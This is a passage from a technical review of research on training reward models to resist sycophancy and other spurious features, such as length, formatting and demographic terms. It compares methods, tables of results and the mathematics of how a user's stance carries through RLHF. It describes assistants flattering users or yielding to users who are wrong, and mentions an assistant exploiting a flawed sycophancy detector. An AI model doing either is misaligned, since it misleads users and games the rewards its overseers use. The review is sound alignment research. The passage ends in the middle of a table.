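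For the test, they added the phrase to chosen and rejected responses with a probability of 30 percent and measured how often each reward model still ranked the chosen response higher. The table gives accuracy on HH-RLHF and four other datasets. The changes, in percentage points, compare each model with a version trained on clean data.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | Change | Other datasets | Change |
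|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| ODIN | 66.7% | not given | 57.5% | not given |
| MMD penalty | 67.1% | not given | 57.9% | not given |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

The earlier methods GoalRM and InfoRM reshape or compress the reward model's internal representation without targeting a specific feature. ODIN, which was designed for length bias, and the MMD penalty both need a label for the feature to be removed.

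The standard model scored 59.2 percent on HH-RLHF, about as low as if it had judged by the phrase alone whenever only one response contained it. This comparison assumes that the phrase was also added independently to each test response, so that it appeared only in the chosen response in 21 percent of pairs and only in the rejected response in another 21 percent. A reward model that judged all of those pairs by the phrase, and kept its usual 70.6 percent accuracy on the rest, would score about 62 percent. If Yang and colleagues instead added the phrase to both responses in a pair together, a fixed bonus for it would cancel, and the drop would have to come from the reward model having learned less about quality.

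CausalRM's small losses are a little surprising, since its objective has no information that identifies the phrase as spurious. When Yang and colleagues removed the adversary, accuracy on the altered HH-RLHF test fell by 3.3 points. Removing the compression penalty on the causal factors lowered it by only 0.5 points, but removing both compression penalties lowered it to 46.0 percent, which is worse than guessing. These tests don't show why the method works, because there are no matching scores on clean dialogue. The adversary also added 3 to 4 points on clean mathematics questions, so it may improve the reward model in general rather than specifically reduce its reliance on the phrase.

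### A higher score on flattering wrong answers can mislead

Li and colleagues also used the phrase "Yes, you are right." to test DIR, the method that limits information about a labeled feature. They added the phrase to only some of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and varied whether it appeared more often in the chosen or the rejected response. The procedure does not require the user to have made a claim that the phrase could agree with.

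They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two versions of a clean evaluation set. The natural version was unaltered. In the flattering version, every rejected response began with the phrase, so a reward model that scored the phrase highly would make more mistakes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Pairs with the phrase | Phrase is in the chosen response | Ordinary: natural | Ordinary: flattering | InfoRM: natural | InfoRM: flattering | DIR: natural | DIR: flattering |
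|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% of the time | 85.5 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 93.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 85.7 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 90.9 |
| 20% | 70% | 85.2 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| 40% | 30% | 86.0 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 87.4 | 93.9 |
| 40% | 50% | 87.0 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 88.0 | 92.2 |
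| 80% | 50% | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4 | 79.7 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

DIR has the best accuracy on the flattering version in eight of the nine settings, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust method. The evidence mostly supports them in the settings that most resemble real agreement bias, where the phrase usually appears in the chosen response. With the phrase in 80 percent of pairs, flattery lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 6.7 points and DIR's by only 1.0. At 20 percent, though, DIR's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the ordinary model's 2.1.

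However, high accuracy on the flattering version is a poor measure of invariance. A reward model that ignored the phrase would score the same on both versions, but one that penalized it would score higher on the flattering version, where the phrase always appears in the worse response. This happened when the phrase had appeared mostly in rejected responses during training. When 40 percent of training pairs were altered and the phrase was in the chosen response 30 percent of the time, adding flattery raised DIR's accuracy by 6.5 points and the ordinary model's by 2.9, so DIR was more sensitive to the phrase.

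Averaged over all nine rows, the absolute gap between the two versions is 3.5 points for the ordinary reward model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. By that measure InfoRM is the most invariant, even though its training doesn't specify which phrase to ignore. Some of these gaps are probably noise, since the paper gives a single accuracy for each setting. DIR's advantage seems to come more from better overall accuracy, and perhaps from a slight bias against the phrase, than from invariance to it.

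DIR reduced sycophancy less when Li and colleagues added a penalty to remove length bias at the same time. Its accuracy on flattering responses fell from 88.6 to 84.4 percent with 40 percent of pairs altered, and from 86.2 to 85.1 percent with 80 percent altered. In both cases it was still more accurate than the ordinary model.

### Penalizing flattery that people like

A single fixed phrase is easy to detect and unlearn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instead used GPT-4o to rewrite whole responses to be more sycophantic. It generated 100 questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and produced a plain response and a sycophantic one for each, using the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to cancel unintended changes. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference.

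The study uses two measures:

- Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the sycophantic response higher.
- Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority prefer different responses.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them. If each prefers the sycophantic response in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, miscalibration is 100 percent.

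To reduce the bias, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response was sycophantic and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to be more sycophantic. They kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They added examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data varied, then fine-tuned reward models on the mixture. They did the same for length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness.

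Miscalibration for sycophancy rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, even though average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Most of the average improvement came from vagueness and jargon. The average difference in skew between the reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench barely changed.

The paper attributes this to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models already preferred sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did. The new pairs reduced that preference further, which moved the reward models away from human judgments.

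The training loss helps explain why this happened. Suppose the chosen response leads by a points on quality, and the reward model gives f points for flattery. Each new pair contributes

−log σ(a − f)

to the loss. With a = 1, this is 0.69 when flattery earns a point, 0.31 when it earns nothing and 0.13 when it costs a point. The loss keeps falling as the penalty for flattery grows, so these pairs have no natural stopping point at f = 0. Stance-swapped copies do have one, because agreement helps in one version and hurts in the other. The researchers could have created a similar balance by also adding flattery to some chosen responses while leaving the rejected ones plain. For a matched set of such pairs, the total loss is lowest when flattery earns nothing.

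Whether the overcorrection did harm depends on the standard of comparison. Miscalibration is measured against the human majority, and people preferred the sycophantic response about half the time, so a reward model that never preferred one would have a miscalibration of about 50 percent. The rise to 44.4 percent is what one would expect from a reward model that had come to prefer sycophantic responses less often than people do. That could be an improvement, given the evidence from Sharma and colleagues that human judgments favor agreement. But the reward models could also now be penalizing responses for being polite or for rightly agreeing, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

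The same study also tested three commercial language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. They preferred the sycophantic response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, far more often than people did. Replacing human raters with models like these would probably have added to the bias.

### Changing what the user says

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, came closer to a real stance swap. They show an assistant the same text twice, once from a user who likes it and once from a user who dislikes it. Each time, the assistant gives feedback and a rating from 1 to 5. The framing gap is the average rating when the user likes the text minus the average when the user dislikes it. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap of zero.

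Their reward model is a weighted sum of scores on a rubric, a list of separately graded behaviors. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, and kept 89 for their experiments. To set the initial weights, they gave the constitution to Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B and had each model rank several responses to the same prompt. They fitted a separate set of weights to each model's rankings.

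The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's weight on it was positive. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gemma had ranked responses separately for users who liked a text and users who disliked it, and its rankings tended to favor feedback that moved toward the user's opinion. Copying the label avoids this problem. A rubric at least makes the mistake visible as a single number with the wrong sign, whereas it would be very hard to find inside an ordinary reward model.

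#### Scoring a response against a neutral one

Gaebler and colleagues found that grading sycophancy from the response alone was unreliable, because warm praise may be deserved. Their grader therefore rewrites the prompt to remove the user's stance, gets a fresh response from the same assistant and compares the two. It is under instructions never to reverse the stance. If the original response has moved toward what the user wants to hear, the shift counts as sycophancy. If it has moved the other way, it counts as what the paper calls performative independence. The modified reward penalizes both:

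new reward = old reward − λ · s · (shift toward the user + shift away from the user),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and s is the standard deviation of the old reward across the candidate responses.

Suppose the assistant would rate a poem 3 if the user gave no opinion. If the user says they dislike the poem, a rating of 2 is a shift toward the user's view and a rating of 4 is a shift away from it. Penalizing only shifts toward the user would not discourage the assistant from contradicting people just to appear independent. Penalizing both shifts makes 3 the best choice.

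Using both rubric items also makes the penalty invariant to the user's stance, at least in principle. A rating of 5 is two steps above the neutral rating whether the user loves the poem or hates it. Reversing the user's opinion changes which of the two items captures the shift, but not their sum. The other rubric items could still make the rest of the reward depend on the user's stance.

#### What happened to the framing gap

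Gaebler and colleagues trained the assistants on 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, each with one opinion from the user. For each text, they generated feedback justifying each of the five possible ratings, then fine-tuned the assistant to produce the version with the highest reward. They tested the assistants on new poems and solutions, and on written arguments, which the training had not included.

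A stronger penalty substantially reduced the framing gap in all three models, and the improvement carried over to the arguments. The paper shows the gap's size only in a graph, where at the stronger settings it is smaller than that of every existing model in the comparison. Gaebler and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to imprecise grading, since a sycophantic response can be selected even under a large penalty if the grader scores its sycophancy too low. Scores on the MMLU exam questions did not consistently decline as the penalty increased.

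This is better evidence about sycophancy than the planted-phrase experiments, because the text stays the same and only the user's opinion changes. But the measure is an average, so an assistant that gave in to some users and contradicted others could score near zero. It also doesn't show whether the ratings are accurate. An assistant that gives every poem a 5 has no framing gap, and a penalty based on its own neutral response would never correct those ratings. Testing on arguments shows whether the training transfers to a new kind of text, but the user still states an opinion outright, so the result is only weak evidence about loaded questions or hints.

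Each comparison also requires an extra response from the assistant, which would take a lot of computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues used a fixed set of candidate responses instead, and they leave open whether an assistant under stronger optimization pressure would find ways to exploit the grader.

### What each study changed

None of these five studies trained a reward model on preference pairs that swapped the user's stance and kept the original label. Gaebler and colleagues used both stances but collected new rankings for each, and the other four studies never changed the user's stance. None of the five reported how often its improved reward model sided with a user's wrong suggestion, the measure Fein and colleagues used for agreement bias in existing reward models.

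| Study | What varied in the reward model's training data | What varied in the test | User's stance or response's wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Which response began "Yes, you are right." | Nothing; the test counted the phrase in the assistant's responses | Wording |
| Yang and colleagues | Which responses began "Sure, here is the response:" | Which responses began with the same phrase | Wording |
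| Li and colleagues | Which response began "Yes, you are right." | Whether the rejected response began with the same phrase | Wording |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Whether the rejected response was sycophantic | Whether a response was plain or sycophantic | Wording |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Whether the user liked or disliked the text, with new rankings for each | Whether the user liked or disliked the same text | Stance |

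## Do the same methods reduce length, style and demographic bias?

Most experiments on training reward models to ignore a spurious feature concern features other than agreement with the user. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses, and researchers can test a fix for this without knowing what the user believes. The results are mostly positive, but some of the improved reward models are still only about as accurate as chance, and a method that reduces formatting bias may not reduce the bias toward agreement.

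### Length

Wang and colleagues grouped responses by length and used their MMD penalties to match score distributions across the groups. They trained reward models on the Alpaca dataset with penalties of different strengths, then trained Llama-3 8B assistants against them. For comparison, they trained 56 assistants against an ordinary reward model, most with an explicit deduction for long responses. The paper gives the results only as graphs, which show that the MMD assistants generally do better against the starting assistant than the comparison assistants do.

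The reward models also ranked 50 responses to each prompt. Stronger MMD penalties moved shorter responses toward the top of the ranking. Either a weaker preference for long responses or a new preference for short ones would produce this trend.

Wang and colleagues avoided edited copies because it is hard to shorten a response without changing anything else. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) did use them in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response had won and had GPT-4o-mini edit responses in two ways. Some edits changed the length but kept the content, for instance by adding or deleting filler, while others kept the length but made the content worse.

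They then checked whether changing only the length of a response reversed a reward model's ranking of the pair. For 47 percent of pairs, the ranking reversed in more than half of the comparisons. They used the reversed rankings as new labels, whereas a stance swap would keep the original label. They also trained the reward model to prefer each original response to a degraded copy of the same length. Using the reversed ranking assumes that the first ranking depended only on length, which is risky because the rewrite may have removed something useful.

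When people had preferred a clearly shorter response, the reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6 to 50.6 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent on both, so the model had stopped favoring longer responses but showed little sign of telling better responses from worse ones.

The trained assistants look much better. On AlpacaEval, a language model compares an assistant's answers with those of a reference assistant. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length, rose from 19.0 to 37.2 percent, while the average response became 45 percent shorter. A reward model that was only guessing seems unlikely to produce this improvement, so this one may have learned something the benchmark pairs didn't measure.

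### Responses under the wrong prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) targeted context-free artifacts in *RRM*, an earlier method that requires no rewriting. These artifacts are response features that influence the preference regardless of the prompt. For each prompt, they combined its own two responses with four borrowed from two other examples. They labeled either of the prompt's own responses as better than any borrowed one, and any two borrowed responses as a tie. This gives 14 new comparisons for each original pair.

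Suppose bold text appears in 80 percent of chosen responses and 20 percent of rejected ones. When a prompt's own responses are compared with borrowed ones, the winners and the losers each contain an equal mix of originally chosen and rejected responses. Bold text then appears in half of each group, so it no longer predicts the label. In the tied pairs, a bonus for bold text raises the loss whenever only one response contains it.

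Liu and colleagues kept a sample of the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. This expanded the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples. They trained Gemma-2-9b-it to compare two responses instead of scoring each one separately. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent.

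They then trained assistants on pairs of responses ranked by each reward model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent, and average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Without the tied pairs, the win rate was still 51.7 percent, so they contributed little.

A borrowed response is usually off topic, so many of these comparisons test only whether a response is relevant. The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, called CROME, adds harder ones. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of them. The better version becomes the chosen response. CROME also uses the tied pairs under unrelated questions described earlier. For a tied pair with margin m, the loss is

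−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ],

which is lowest when m = 0.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Gemma-2-9B reward models that score each response separately.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

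CROME's advantage over RRM comes mainly from safety, and it does slightly worse on both kinds of chat. The researchers also used reWordBench, Wu and colleagues' altered version of RewardBench, to test versions of the models that compare two responses directly. CROME was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 percent from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM, so much of its lead on the altered questions already existed on the original ones.

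Neither method does much to train a reward model to ignore the user's stance. Agreement depends on both the prompt and the response, so it isn't a context-free artifact. When "It is B" is paired with an unrelated question, it doesn't agree with anything the user said, so labeling it as tied with another response doesn't affect a bonus for agreement. The tied pairs could reduce a bonus for stock phrases such as "Yes, you are right", which can appear under any prompt.

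CROME's edits to factual accuracy don't reliably help either. If the user correctly guessed B, changing "It is B" to "It is A" makes the response both wrong and contrary to the user's guess, so training can still increase the reward model's bonus for agreement. As with ordinary preference pairs, the method would discourage that bonus only if the data happened to include enough users who were wrong.

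### Reweighting examples that depend on style

*DynaCF* gives less weight to training examples whose margin changes when the chosen response's surface features change. It improved accuracy most on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected response has the more attractive style. Accuracy there rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on the easy part barely changed.

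The smaller model therefore went from being misled by style more often than not to doing no better than chance. The method edits only chosen responses, so it can't detect when a reward model overscores a rejected response because of its formatting. The experiments also did not train an assistant with the improved reward models.

The same calculation could use stance swaps instead of style edits. But reweighting adds no examples where the user is wrong, so it would be a weak substitute for adding the swapped copies.

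### Topics that predict the answer

Length and formatting are properties of a response, whereas a user's stance is in the prompt, so both responses share it. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the biasing feature was also in the prompt. They asked assistants to classify reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review involved a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. A reward model could then learn to favor the answer "positive" whenever a review mentioned food.

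They trained an assistant against each reward model and measured how much the concept's presence pushed its answers toward "positive" or "negative". The table shows the absolute size of this bias, averaged over three concepts in each dataset. The last two columns give average accuracy on reviews without and with the concept.

| Reviews | Reward model | Bias | Accuracy without concept | Accuracy with concept |
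|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 13.9 | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| Yelp | Conditional MMD | 0.6 | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Yelp | Unconditional MMD | 3.8 | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Amazon shoes | Ordinary | 9.9 | 59.5% | 67.0% |
| Amazon shoes | Conditional MMD | 1.8 | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Amazon shoes | Unconditional MMD | 2.3 | 58.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB films | Ordinary | 18.2 | 74.4% | 73.9% |
| IMDB films | Conditional MMD | 6.2 | 60.6% | 57.6% |
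| IMDB films | Unconditional MMD | 11.7 | 87.9% | 88.0% |

Both penalties reduced the bias in all three datasets. On Yelp they also raised accuracy by almost 30 points, a gain that seems too large to come only from removing a shortcut. Telling positive reviews from negative ones is normally easy for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the ordinary training may have gone badly for other reasons.

On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced the bias by two-thirds but left the assistant much less accurate than ordinary training did. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and leave its cause to future work. An assistant that guessed at random would show no concept bias, so the reduction is not much of an achievement here. A stance experiment that reported only how often the assistant changed its answer could have the same problem.

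### Decisions about people and answers to people

For demographic bias, Wang and colleagues used 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that contained words related to demographics, such as "elderly", "woman" or "Asian". They tested the trained assistants on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. A "yes" always benefits the person. Every question states the person's age. Explicit questions also state gender and race, while implicit questions use a name to suggest them.

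The scores below estimate how strongly each attribute affects the decision, with lower scores meaning less discrimination.

| Training | Explicit: average | Implicit: gender | Implicit: race | Implicit: age | Implicit: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.334 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.224 |
| Conditional MMD | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.158 |
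| Unconditional MMD | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.107 |

On the explicit questions, the penalties roughly undid the small increase in discrimination caused by ordinary training. The effect of age instead rose, from 0.007 with the ordinary reward model to 0.018 with either penalty. Improvements were larger on the implicit questions, but mostly for age, which those questions still state outright. Results for the attributes suggested by names were mixed. The conditional penalty made gender discrimination worse, and the unconditional one hardly changed the effect of race.

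These questions vary the person being judged rather than the user. An assistant could treat every patient equally and still answer differently when the doctor asking mentions being a woman. A test for that would keep the patient the same, change only what the doctor says about herself, and measure whether the margin between "yes" and "no" changes.

The identity tests by Harry and colleagues and by Demir and colleagues, described earlier, showed that scores can shift with the identity mentioned in the prompt. Neither result shows whether training on swapped identities would remove the shift.

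### When a correction works only on average

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested how corrected reward models choose between responses. One correction estimates how scores rise with length across a whole dataset, then subtracts that trend from each score. They applied it to five reward models, using 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt.

The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares. Three of the four more recent reward models ended up with a stronger length bias, and all four now tended to score shorter responses higher.

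For example, suppose a reward model gives 0 to both responses to an easy question, which are 100 and 200 words long, and 2 to both responses to a harder question, which are 300 and 400 words long. The model has no length bias within either question, but the best-fitting line across all four responses rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that trend puts the longer response to each question 0.8 points behind the shorter one.

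The trend in this example comes from offsets between prompts, which do not affect training with a single reward model. Real reward models may have had the same problem. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, the correction left all five models favoring longer responses, which could happen if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores.

Correcting the reward models had modest effects on the responses they selected. On AlpacaEval, the corrected models' choices had length-controlled win rates between 48.2 and 51.2 percent against the original models' choices. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent for one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point for the others.

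A different correction, from Fein and colleagues, did better. They had used long and short responses to the same prompt to estimate a direction associated with length in the reward model's internal activations, then removed it. In the new test, this reduced the size of the length bias within AlpacaEval prompts for all five models and improved the selected responses for four of them. Any measure of agreement bias should likewise compare responses to the same question, as a paired-margin penalty does.

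### What else changes when one bias goes

Removing one bias can change other behavior. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant with a reward deduction for every token it wrote. The strongest deduction reduced the average response from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But on open-ended trivia questions, accuracy fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the assistant's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent.

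The researchers think training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. This is plausible, since other work has found that reward models favor confident answers, but the researchers did not test whether confidence earned more reward during this training. The fall in accuracy is also much larger than the rise in confidence. Because a deduction for length rewards brevity, the experiment is weaker evidence about methods that train a reward model to be indifferent to length.

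They also analyzed 14,375 responses from eight assistants to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the assistant and the post. A correction that favored short responses might therefore encourage sycophancy. The trivia experiment tested this by having users challenge the assistant's correct answers, and there was no significant change in how often the assistant abandoned them.

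Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably show whether a correction will help. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction can improve the assistant, make it worse, or shift it toward another spurious feature.

The reason is easiest to see when the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Removing a bonus of b points per unit of feature i then changes the average of any other feature j by

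−β · b · Cov(i, j),

where Cov(i, j) is their covariance in the starting policy's responses. If the two features tend to occur together, removing the reward for one also reduces the other. A test set can't reveal this unless its responses resemble those of the policy.

The same reasoning applies to agreement. If responses that agree with the user tend to be shorter, removing a bonus for agreement should make the assistant's responses somewhat longer. If users are usually right, agreement and accuracy tend to occur together, so removing the bonus can lower average accuracy.

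This happens in the earlier example about Australia's capital. Suppose 80 percent of users guess correctly and the starting policy picks each answer half the time. With β = 1, the assistant trained with the biased reward model is right 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the one trained with the invariant model. With β = 4, the first assistant reaches only 82 percent because it nearly always gives the wrong answer to users who guessed wrong, while the second reaches 98 percent.

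## What happens to an assistant trained on a stance-invariant reward?

An invariant reward does not guarantee an invariant assistant, because the starting policy may already tend to agree with whatever the user suggests. The formula for the trained policy shows how much of that tendency remains after training.

### The stance's effect before and after training

Taking logarithms in the earlier formula for comparing two responses gives

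log[ π(A | x) / π(B | x) ] = log[ π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) ] + β · [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ].

The left side is the log-odds of answer A against answer B after training. Training takes the old log-odds and adds β times the margin. (β multiplies the reward here, as before.) Now take two users who ask the same question but have different stances, and subtract one user's equation from the other's:

stance effect after training = stance effect before training + β · (difference between the two margins).

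If the reward model is margin invariant, the last term is zero, so the stance shifts the log-odds by the same amount as it did before training, no matter how strong the optimization is.

Suppose A is wrong, B is right, and the starting policy picks A 60 percent of the time when the user suggests A and 20 percent when the user suggests B. The table shows how often the assistant picks A after training with β = 1.

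| Policy | User suggests A | User suggests B | Stance effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.79 |
| Invariant reward, B ahead by 1 point | 36% | 8% | 1.79 |
| Same reward plus 1.5 points for agreement | 71% | 2% | 4.79 |

Both users get better answers with the invariant reward than with no training, but the odds of the wrong answer are still six times as high for the user who suggested it as for the other user. With the agreement bonus, they are about 120 times as high.

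The improvement comes entirely from B being the better answer. On a matter of taste, where neither answer deserves a higher score, the margin is zero and the assistant keeps its original 60 and 20 percent. On factual questions, stronger optimization can make the lean hard to notice. For example, with β = 4, the invariant reward lowers the two figures to about 3 percent and 0.5 percent.

The gap in percentages can also grow. If the starting policy picks A 95 percent of the time for one user and 76 percent for the other, training on the invariant reward with β = 1 lowers those figures to 87 and 54 percent. The gap widens from 19 to about 34 points, although the stance effect in log-odds stays the same. Someone who measured sycophancy by how often the assistant changes its answer would wrongly conclude that the reward had increased it.

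This guarantee covers only two specific responses, but a real assistant can argue for A in many ways. Suppose the starting policy writes a bare "It is A" for most users but a detailed, persuasive case for A when the user suggests it. If the reward model adds 1.5 points to the persuasive version for every user, the user who suggested A gets the wrong answer 71 percent of the time, just as with the agreement bonus. Training has strengthened the effect of the user's stance even though the reward is invariant to it. This worry seems realistic because persuasive sycophantic replies often outscored corrections in the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

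### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimization makes an assistant more likely to agree with a false stance. Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

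For the user who suggests A in the example, m₁ is 4.48 and m₀ is 2.72 with the agreement bonus, so agreement rises by 11 points. Without the bonus, m₁ is 1 and agreement falls by 24 points.

Agreement rises whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a policy that is already almost certain of its answer changes little unless the difference in scores is large. A few unusually high scores can outweigh many low ones, because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials of the scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90 percent of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10 percent score 4. Agreeing responses have the lower average score, and training with β = 0.1 slightly reduces agreement, from 60 to 59 percent. With β = 1, training raises it from 60 to 78 percent.

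Best-of-N behaves similarly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in agreement is N times the covariance, under the starting policy, between agreeing and U^(N−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher than the given response. As N grows, only responses near the top of the ranking matter. In the example with N = 4, when the user suggests A, best-of-N with the invariant reward selects the wrong answer only if all four samples are wrong, which happens 13 percent of the time. With the agreement bonus, it selects the wrong answer if any sample is wrong, which happens 97 percent of the time.

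Shapira and colleagues tested the theory by splitting their prompts according to whether agreeing or correcting responses had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-N to responses from an instruction-tuned model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. They had measured the scores on a different model's responses, so the reward model's preference seems to carry over between policies.

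The theorem covers agreement with a false stance for any reason. One such reason is a reward model that wrongly scores A above B for every user, and invariance would not fix that error.

### Penalizing agreement directly

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false stance. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting level is

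λ* = max( 0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀) ).

Among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting policy, this penalty provably produces the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. It shifts probability between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct them, but doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group, so the assistant should keep most of the other things it learned from the reward model.

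However, the goal is only to return the wrong answer to its starting rate. In the example, a penalty of λ* = 0.5 does this, bringing the rate back to 60 percent. A penalty of 1.5 cancels the agreement bonus and lowers the rate to 36 percent, the same as under the invariant reward.

A larger penalty can remove sycophancy that was there before training. A penalty of about 2.4 points on every agreeing response, right or wrong, makes the assistant pick A 18 percent of the time for both users. Of that, 1.5 points cancel the reward model's bonus for agreement, and the other 0.9 offset the starting policy's tendency to agree. The assistant is now stance-invariant because the reward is biased against agreement by 0.9 points.

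The right penalty varies from question to question. Suppose that on another question the starting policy ignores the user and picks the wrong answer 40 percent of the time. With the same penalty, it would give the wrong answer to 9 percent of users who suggest it and 38 percent of users who suggest the right one, so the assistant would have learned to contradict people. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by penalizing agreement only when the user is wrong, but then someone has to know which users are wrong. They also suggest using one penalty for all such prompts, since calculating a separate one for each would take too much computation.

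Any version needs an agreement detector to check each new response during training. The detector could be a language model acting as judge, a small classifier, or a linear probe, which uses a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to agreement. An invariant reward model doesn't need a detector during training, because the people who built its swapped dataset have already identified the stances.

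In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe on labeled examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic text, then subtracted its output from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The result is encouraging, but best-of-N is a fairly weak test because it can only choose among responses the starting policy already produces. Reinforcement learning might produce new ways of agreeing that the probe misses. A probe may also penalize warranted agreement, since Fein and colleagues found that linear classifiers had trouble distinguishing agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with one who is right.

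Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty. They warn that users often imply a stance rather than state it, which makes mild endorsement hard to tell from neutrality. They also warn that an assistant trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Where does the starting lean come from?

An invariant reward would prevent most sycophancy if assistants learn it mainly from preference training, but would help much less if they pick it up earlier.

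Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared versions of three open models saved after each stage of training. They used three tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues back, how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion, and how often it shows social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a questionable premise. Scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

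| Test | Model | Pretraining only | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
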